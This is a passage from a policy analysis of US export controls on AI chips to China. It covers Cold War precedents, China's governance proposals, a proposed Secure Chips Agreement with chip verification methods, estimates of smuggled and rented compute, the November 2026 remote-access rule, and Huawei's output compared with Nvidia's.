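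If acquired technology narrowed the lead that much, blocking more of it would presumably have preserved some of that lead. But the department was responsible for defending the controls and had reason to stress the harm from leaks. The controls probably delayed the Soviet Union in electronics, but no one has clearly separated that delay from the effects of central planning. Levin and her colleagues themselves favour short, precise control lists, agreed with allies, to protect a lead in sensitive technology.

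*Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that China will adapt to export controls more successfully than the Soviet Union did, because Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology. Its examples are solar cells, where China supplies about 80 per cent of world exports, and electric-car batteries, where it accounts for about 80 per cent of world production. But a country that uses chips well also gains more from each one it buys, which is a reason to withhold them. The weak effects of controls on the Soviet Union are therefore a poor guide to their effects on China.

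Advanced chips also differ from much Cold War technology in the quantity a user needs. In the early 1980s, Japanese and Norwegian firms illegally sold the Soviet Union a few milling machines, which it could use repeatedly to make quieter submarine propellers. A frontier AI developer needs thousands of chips, so occasional smuggling helps it much less.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that computing power depended almost entirely on hardware during the Cold War, while AI developers can now compensate for limited hardware with better algorithms. But better algorithms mainly help a follower, because advancing the frontier still takes ever more compute, as Sanders told The Cipher Brief. Chip controls should therefore do more to stop China from leading than from following.

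Cold War export controls may also have hurt the seller's own industry. *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, says tighter controls on machine tools in the 1980s drove American makers out of business. Japanese competitors were also taking their customers at the time, so the controls are probably not the whole explanation. Nvidia, by contrast, has had more orders than it could fill.

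### Chinese chips, American revenue and foreign buyers

If bans protect Huawei, Chinese chip output should have grown faster since 2022 than it would have under Beijing's industrial policy alone. When American chips return, that growth should slow or Chinese chipmakers should lose customers. Rising output is weak evidence by itself, because China was already paying to build a domestic industry before the controls. Better evidence would be which chips Chinese developers buy when both H200s and Huawei chips are available and Beijing lets them choose. If they bought H200s while the state kept expanding domestic production just as quickly, Nvidia would gain sales, but the sales would create little lasting Chinese dependence on American technology.

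If the revenue argument is right, selling chips to China will increase American chip makers' total income and research spending. That effect should be small while chips are scarce and larger once the makers have spare capacity.

Huang predicted that in a few years the United States would want to sell its technology in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and would regret having given up China. Chinese hardware could win those markets only if Huawei had enough chips to export and Chinese models ran so well on them that buyers accepted an older manufacturing process. Patel thought this unlikely if Nvidia had moved to 1.6 nanometres while Huawei remained at 7. Huang answered that chip design and software matter more than transistors. He said Nvidia's Blackwell generation performs 50 times better than the one before it, though its transistors improved by only about 75 per cent.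 But then Huawei would have to match Nvidia's designers as well as its manufacturing. Huang's fear would not come true if foreign companies ran Chinese models on Nvidia chips, since they would still be buying American hardware.

Ding's theory will take longer to test, and the evidence will come from productivity in ordinary industries. The United States could protect its lead in frontier models and still lose the larger economic competition if China's economy gained more from AI than America's did.

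## The argument for common rules instead of technology denial

Some people judge the chip controls more by whether they help or hinder international agreement on AI than by whether they keep the United States ahead. China's government says the controls obstruct agreement and wants such barriers removed. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that treating AI as a race leads governments to drop safeguards they all need. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would keep the controls but make access to chips depend on how a country regulates AI.

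### China's case

China has made much the same objection since October 2023, when President Xi Jinping launched an initiative on AI governance. The initiative opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", according to *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out China's alternative to technology denial. It asks governments to remove technology barriers, build cross-border open-source communities and help poorer countries develop data centres and computing power. It names the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance and proposes that countries recognise one another's safety assessments. The plan does not mention export controls or the United States. Its call for open exchange covers only "non-sensitive technology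 resources", which leaves each government free to decide what to withhold.

China was blunter in June 2026. In the white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), its State Council Information Office accused unnamed countries of building "small yards with high walls", a play on Jake Sullivan's phrase for restricting a few technologies tightly. It also accused them of applying their own laws abroad, as the United States does with foreign-made chips. The office argued that rules win wide recognition only when all countries help to write them on equal terms. That is plausible for technical standards, which work best when everyone uses them, but an agreement on the safety of frontier models could start with far fewer countries, as long as they included the United States and China.

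Xi repeated the complaint when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. China's planning agency released a cooperation plan at the same event. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026), lists wider access to computing power among the plan's eight initiatives but gives no amounts.

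So far, China mostly shares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Sharing them also serves China's interests. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of China specialists published by Stanford's DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said the popularity of these models gives China a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Huang wanted other countries to depend on American chips in the same way. Schaefer also noted speculation that rising costs and safety risks will lead Chinese companies to stop releasing their best models openly.

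Openness may also protect China from American restrictions, because its developers can run and adapt open models without a foreign company's permission. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around major American policy changes. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The Chinese rise was 12 times as large, but it amounts to one extra copy per project every seven weeks, and other events at the time may explain part of it. China had also promoted open collaboration since 2015, long before the chip controls.

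China also restricts exports. Since April 2025, it has required a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including two that are critical for magnets in electric cars and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In October 2025, China announced controls on five more, which also applied to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The American foreign direct product rule works in much the same way. China paused the October measures after Xi met President Trump, then extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

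China has also suspended, until 27 January, a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers use. It still forbids sales of such dual-use goods to the American military, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the state-run Global Times. A Chinese trade researcher told the newspaper that the controls protect national security, which is also the American reason for restricting chips. China's conduct suggests that it objects more to being the target of export controls than to export controls in general. Excluding China could still make agreement harder.

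### Racing and safeguards

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that governments have come to believe they must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The article calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". If the United States drops a rule to gain a few months, China has a reason to do the same, and both end up with fewer safeguards without gaining much on each other. Each is also exposed to the other's mistakes, because a model that helps a small group make a biological weapon, or a system that escapes human control, could do harm far beyond the country that built it.

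This reasoning has influenced American politics. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The ban did not become law.

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules slow innovation, and being ahead makes a country safer. Against the first condition, Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. But a gap in test scores does not measure how many months one side is behind, and it tends to shrink as both sides approach the maximum score. Against the second, Abiri reports that companies find that well-designed rules streamline their work. However, much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation and may not apply to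 rules that delay the release of a model.

The argument is against deregulation, and chip controls are a form of regulation. A government could deny chips to China while regulating its own developers strictly, which is roughly what Amodei proposes. Abiri's claim about short leads is a more direct objection to the controls. If a lead disappears within months, it can't provide the time for safety work that Amodei expects. If the controls make the lead last, they might ease the pressure on American developers, as Anthropic argues, but Chinese developers might cut corners to catch up.

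There is less evidence that China is dropping safeguards. Schaefer expects it to require more testing before companies release models. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told DigiChina that Chinese officials gave the safety of the underlying models low priority while those models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. If Lu is right, holding China back could also delay its interest in safety. However, Lu relies largely on speeches and cautions that action may not follow.

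### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes turning the chip controls into a treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). NPT members may not export nuclear material to a country that does not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check compliance. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same rule to the most advanced AI chips, and a new International AI Agency would set the safeguards and monitor compliance.

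The suppliers would be the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which together control the essential steps of production. They would sell large quantities of these chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that failed could qualify later by changing its rules. The agreement would exclude ordinary chips and cover only about one chip in 400,000.

To qualify, a country would have to regulate any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. Belfield starts from 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times what the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier would need. The rules would become stricter over time:

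- Developers would notify the government before a large training run. Later they might have to show that the run was acceptably safe and wait for approval.
- They would report how they protect their models from theft, and eventually meet a security standard high enough to stop foreign intelligence services.
- Owners of large data centres would report their facilities and any very large jobs they ran for foreign customers. Auditors would later check how they used their chips.
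- Developers would share the results of safety tests. Independent testers would then run their own, and a regulator could block a release.

When Belfield wrote, an American executive order already required some of this reporting, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United States would find it hard to hold buyers to rules that it did not apply to its own developers.

Belfield expects countries to comply because chips go out of date within a few years, so a stockpile would not protect a country for long. Suppliers also have a reason to take part, since they would not want developers drawn to a "compute haven" that leaves them unregulated. The plan assumes that larger training runs will keep producing better models. Belfield accepts that it would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough to replace compute, or if developers could spread a run over many small sites. Ansari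 reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are far larger.

The suppliers would build the regime in stages, first giving every advanced chip an identity number and recording its owners from factory to disposal. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough for a first version. Next, the suppliers would hold the last recorded owner responsible for any missing chip and have auditors check random samples. They would then require security features in the chips themselves, and only after that withhold chips from countries outside the regime.

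Random checks can work well even when they cover few chips. If 1 per cent of a country's registered chips had disappeared, an auditor who tried to locate 300 randomly chosen chips from the register would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The method would not detect unregistered chips.

### What inspectors could check

A treaty on AI training would need to establish how chips are being used as well as who owns them. Ansari graded 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they were to deployment in April 2026. "Near-term" methods need engineering work but no basic research, while "speculative" ones have no clear path to a working system. The table shows the methods that matter most for a treaty.

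| What inspectors need to know or control | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Power records and infrared images | Usable now | Can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
| Who rents large amounts of compute | Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Misses privately owned data centres |
| Whether declared chips are present | Visits to data centres | Usable now | Takes many staff and gives no continuous view |
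| Who holds each chip, and where | Chip registry and location checks | Near-term | Depends on complete registration |
| How much computing a chip has done | Tamper-resistant counter in the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Whether a training run followed the rules | Training records that inspectors can replay | Needs research | No efficient method with proven security |
| Whether a large run may begin | Chips that start only when several governments approve | Speculative | No prototype |

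Current methods can show that a large data centre exists and roughly how heavily it is used. Software can also recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests. But Ansari found no systematic tests against an operator trying to disguise the work, the case that matters most for a treaty.

Replaying parts of a training run would provide much better evidence. The developer would save copies of the model's parameters at intervals and record the data used in between. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the training from one saved copy and check that it produces the next. Since the parameters are valuable secrets, one proposal is to run this check on a computer cluster that both sides trust.

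Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop counters and similar features, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. If work had begun in April 2026, the features would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case the suppliers could no longer insist on the features. Ansari suggests it would be enough for inspectors to be able to see that someone had tampered with a chip, which is a lower standard than making tampering impossible.

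An early treaty would therefore have to rely heavily on visits to data centres, which governments often resist. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to inspections delayed arms control agreements during the Cold War, and that the IAEA did not agree on its model inspection rules until 13 years after its founding.

### Why China might refuse

The United States designed the chip controls to hold China back, so China has little reason to join a regime built on them. Belfield expects the new agency to consist of American allies, because of hostility between the two governments, China's objections to the controls and fears of Chinese spying. Without China, the agreement could still bind American developers and large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but it would leave out the country whose progress American politicians cite as a reason to drop safeguards.

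Belfield replies that the agreement would treat China better than the existing controls, which deny it advanced chips whatever it does. The agreement would at least offer "a path for loosening" if China accepted verifiable safeguards. This reply was more persuasive in 2024. Since January 2026, the United States has been willing to consider selling China the H200, on conditions unrelated to how China regulates frontier models. The agreement would now be useful to China mainly as a way to get newer chips such as the B300.

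China would also have to believe that compliance would bring it chips. Under Belfield's plan, suppliers could reassess a country that came into compliance, but would not promise to sell to it. The same paper proposes a joint frontier AI project for the United States and its allies, and Belfield expects both this project and the chips agreement to keep preventing China from competing at the frontier. This expectation makes the offer hard to believe. The offer is also open to Goldstein and Salib's objection that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

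Chips that another government could switch off would be harder still for China to accept. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote shutdown is political, because many countries would refuse to give a rival that power. Requiring several governments to agree before a shutdown might help, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

The suppliers could make the offer more credible by committing in advance to sell a fixed quantity of current chips to any country that passed inspection. The United States would then have to give up part of the lead that the controls are meant to protect. China would have to open its data centres to foreign inspectors, which it did not offer to do in either the 2025 action plan or Xi's speech.

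## How many restricted chips Chinese developers still reach

No outside inspector counts the chips in China's data centres, so researchers estimate the total from trade records, court cases and company reports. The broadest estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI, is that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

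These estimates start from customs records, which show the type, value and origin of goods crossing a border. A researcher adds up the AI chips and servers that a country imports, subtracts those it re-exports, and adds what its own factories produce. To convert dollars into compute, the researcher must then assume which chips the servers contained and what they cost. The result is approximate, because customs categories often include both AI servers and ordinary ones, and smugglers may misdescribe a shipment or not declare it.

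The shares also count chips by location, so a chip in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even when a company in Beijing rents it. To measure what Chinese developers can use, researchers have to add smuggled and rented chips to those that China bought legally or made. They express the total in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e and the H20 as 0.15. The unit understates the H20's usefulness for inference because it doesn't account for memory.

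### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute, and roughly as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. Typically, a company outside China orders servers as if for its own use and passes them to brokers, who sell them to Chinese customers.

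Epoch estimated the trade from both ends. At the export end, it collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), went missing or left the legal supply chain. The Supermicro prosecution (about 141,000 H100e) and the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company (about 111,000 H100e), account for nine-tenths of the alleged compute.

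Epoch lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, but treated anything from 10 to 80 per cent as plausible. That uncertainty is the main reason the final range is so wide. If 200,000 H100e in the known cases did reach China, the true total is 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. The estimate of a quarter draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. Epoch chose a fairly high rate because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

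At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in 2024, assumed to be 38 to 150, by the number of chips each sold that year, assumed to be about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who do not use a dealer. Reporters have been able to interview dealers because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. For both ends, Epoch repeatedly drew a random value for each unknown and recalculated the total. The median was 530,000 H100e for the export end and 700,000 for the Chinese end.

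Epoch averaged the two sets of results, which narrowed the range. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods have different sources of error, but both rely on some of the same news reports.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used that figure to reach 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, and Epoch adapted CNAS's model of dealers. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges.

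Trade figures provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling. A Malaysian exporter would have reason to hide such a shipment, but a Chinese importer would not. Goods shipped through a third country could explain part of the gap, because China may record them as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia records them as exports to the third country. If the missing $3.2 billion bought as much compute per dollar as Epoch assumes for the Supermicro servers, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate.

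The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary from December. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. That is well above Epoch's median, but Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025.

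Much smaller quantities can matter for military research. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a frontier model, but enough to run one or support weapons research. No plausible level of enforcement would stop every purchase of that size.

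### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully use chips over a network that they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover the sale of remote computing capacity, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer sends data and gets back results, while the chip stays where it is.

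Chinese companies needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even for data centres abroad. In May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that this requirement covers their foreign subsidiaries (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy a single H100, but it could rent thousands from a Malaysian company without a licence.

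ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of about 1.03 million H100 chips (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) through data centers outside China. It assigned a range to each known project, then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest known project is a ByteDance cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia, and the smaller INF Tech rents a cluster whose chip count is public. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers, but none would say.

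The time data takes to travel between China and the data centre should matter little for large training runs, though it leads ChinaTalk to doubt that Chinese developers can use this compute for them. The heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same building, and the developer mostly needs to send instructions and collect the finished model. The *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models abroad also suggests that distance is not a serious barrier. Chinese restrictions on sending user data overseas are probably a greater barrier.

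This route stayed open while the Commerce Department took 18 months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had abandoned in May 2025. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use, according to the Reuters report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

### The November 2026 rule

The replacement is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the agency filed on 16 November and put into force three days later. The rule restricts rentals indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips to data centres that rent out compute. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the centre will provide "significant volumes" of compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in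 China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. An operator that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips must also get a licence. Officials decide each application case by case.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat should work best on operators that plan to expand, since they will need more American chips.

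Compute counts as significant when it exceeds 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide. Dividing by the TPP of each chip shows how small this is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s, or 12,000,000 ÷ 56,000 ≈ 214 B300s.

A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about eight months to train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier. Chinese start-ups and researchers can therefore still rent modest amounts of computing power, but a frontier developer cannot rent a useful training cluster without a licence. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. It should restrict training more than inference, because a company can serve users from many small, separate sites.

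The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that an online service shows each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But ByteDance, which built its business on recommending videos, is also one of China's leading AI developers. The same chips can be used for recommender systems and for AI development, so officials will need a way to check how the company uses them.

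A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The agency chose these five because it considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high there, and the commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exemption covers only this licence, so an American cloud company in Johor still comes under the worldwide restriction if it rents large amounts of compute to Chinese customers.

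By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Some of it may resume if operators get licences. The firm thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and run more of their inference abroad. Any effect on the quality of Chinese models will take longer to appear.

### Checking where chips are

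The Megaspeed dispute shows how much the controls depend on someone investigating suspicious evidence. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch, but Nvidia's records of equipment at Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. The other roughly 50,000 could be in China, in storage or in a data centre missing from those records, and Epoch's calculation allows for none having reached China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls.

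With a gap of this size, randomly checking seven chips from a complete register would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Finding out where the missing chips went takes much longer, and the government then has to agree on what to do.

In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had favoured putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the new rule, names the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's authors. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, McGuire called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens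 AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have since asked for records of how officials handled the Megaspeed case. Commerce still has to administer the rule, so its strictness in practice will depend largely on whether Commerce is willing to refuse licences.

Some members of Congress want chips to report their own location. A server at a known place would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was still in Johor and not on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would need a secret key that smugglers could not copy. The test would help against smuggling but not against illegal rentals, because it does not identify who is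 using the chip.

By the summer of 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the Chip Security Act, which would require such tracking and make chip companies report suspected misuse, according to *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute. The full House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to cloud access. If enacted, it would provide a firmer basis than the November rule, which a later administration could withdraw without Congress's approval. Some lawmakers wanted to attach provisions from these and related bills to the annual defence bill.

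The American Action Forum warns of higher compliance costs and lost foreign sales for American companies, but does not estimate either. Under the November rule, data-centre operators must find out who ultimately owns their customers, and officials must examine licence applications one at a time. Location checks could reduce site visits, but chip makers would have to build and maintain the system. The largest cost may be lost business, since the $12.58 billion SemiAnalysis counted arose in less than three weeks.

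### China's compute by source

ChinaTalk's estimate, made before the November rule, brings the four sources together. The shares in the table come from its central figures.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range (H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
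| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Nearly half of the legally purchased compute came from about 1.5 million H20s, and another third came from A800s and H800s. The table leaves out H200s because ChinaTalk could not confirm any orders. Huawei chips provided more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese chips. The table's figure for Chinese chips is based on their rated speeds, which they may not reach in practice.

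A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute needed to train and serve China's models, also came to about 2.8 million H100e. The match is encouraging, but both methods have such wide margins of error that it could be partly luck. The figures also fit Epoch's customs estimate. The chips inside China total about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 per cent of a world total of roughly 20 million, and rented chips raise the share to 14 per cent. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. On average, each owned about as much as all Chinese developers combined could reach.

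Smuggled and rented chips together supply about half of China's total compute, so the controls have denied China much less compute than the official sales figures suggest. With Epoch's higher smuggling estimate, the share rises to about 55 per cent. If the November rule ended all rentals and Chinese companies found no replacement, they would lose more than a third of their compute, over twice what they would lose if smuggling stopped.

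Licensing decisions could easily outweigh those gains from enforcement. An H200 counts as one H100e, so if China imported three million in a single year, as in McGuire's hypothetical, they would add more compute than all four sources in the table combined.

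## Whether the controls hastened China's own chip industry

Chinese-made chips supply about a third of the compute that Chinese developers have access to. Critics of the controls say the United States helped create this industry by leaving Chinese buyers with no alternative. They claim both that the controls pushed China to work harder on its own chips and that this work is closing the gap with Nvidia. There is good evidence of greater effort, but Chinese output remains far behind Nvidia's.

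### State support before and after 2022

China was spending heavily on its chip industry long before the controls. In 2014 and 2015, its government began its most ambitious programme for chipmakers and their suppliers. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts public funding since then at about $150 billion, nearly three times what the United States authorised in its 2022 CHIPS Act. The government wanted Chinese-made chips to meet 70 per cent of domestic demand by the end of 2025, but they met only about 30 per cent. In its 2017 AI plan, the government also named hardware as a weak point, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

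Foreign chips and tools generally worked better than Chinese ones, so money alone could not make Chinese companies buy domestic products. The controls gave them a new reason to switch, because the US government might cut off any foreign supplier. According to CSIS, Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. Their share of the market for etching and thin-film deposition tools has reached 40 per cent.

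CSIS attributes this shift to the controls. The timing fits, but subsidies and better Chinese tools probably contributed too. CSIS thinks most of the gains came from equipment for older manufacturing processes, which are of little use for AI chips. It also links a 9.8 per cent fall in China's chip output in 2022 to the controls, but they began only in October of that year.

Huawei increased its spending most visibly, buying $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024 after buying almost none in 2022, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. That made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that would make China more than 70 per cent self-sufficient across the chip supply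 chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. China missed a similar target for 2025 by a wide margin.

### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

Beijing also protects Chinese chipmakers by limiting what their customers may buy from Nvidia. In July 2026, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be under 200,000 (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026), less than half of what they had requested (Zafar, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, 2026). The companies could use the chips only for training and had to run inference on Chinese ones, according to a South Korean news report (권, *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*, 2026). Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*,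 2026) that Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training compute without giving up on self-sufficiency.

The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November, Reuters reported that 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong (cited in Mark, 2026, *600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stranded in Hong Kong*). If Reuters's unnamed sources are right, those chips have about two-thirds the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

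The July requests suggest that many Chinese developers would still choose Nvidia if they could. Huawei therefore has some of its customers because Beijing limits who can buy Nvidia's chips. Allowing Nvidia to sell more H200s would not expose Huawei to full competition as long as Beijing decides who may buy them. This weakens Jensen Huang's argument that American sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology.

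### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million. Epoch based the Huawei figure on the memory available for each Ascend model. Multiplying the number of chips of each model by its rated speed relative to an H100 gives the model's contribution in H100-equivalents (H100e).

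| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | 867,000 |

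The total is close to Epoch's own estimate of 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's chips are mostly from its two newest generations and average about 3.9 H100e each, which brings its output to 23 million. Huawei's share is therefore

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent.

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is between six and seven times as fast, so Huawei produces about 4 per cent as much computing power. Even at the ends of Epoch's ranges most favourable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 per cent. McGuire also got about 4 per cent, using higher figures for both companies.

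These figures cover only Huawei and Nvidia, so they leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, and American ones, such as Google. Even a small share of Nvidia's output is a large amount for China. Huawei's production in 2026 would roughly equal ChinaTalk's estimate of all the Chinese-made compute in use. But about 42 per cent of the compute in the table depends on foreign memory, which Huawei can no longer buy legally.

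### Lithography and transistor density

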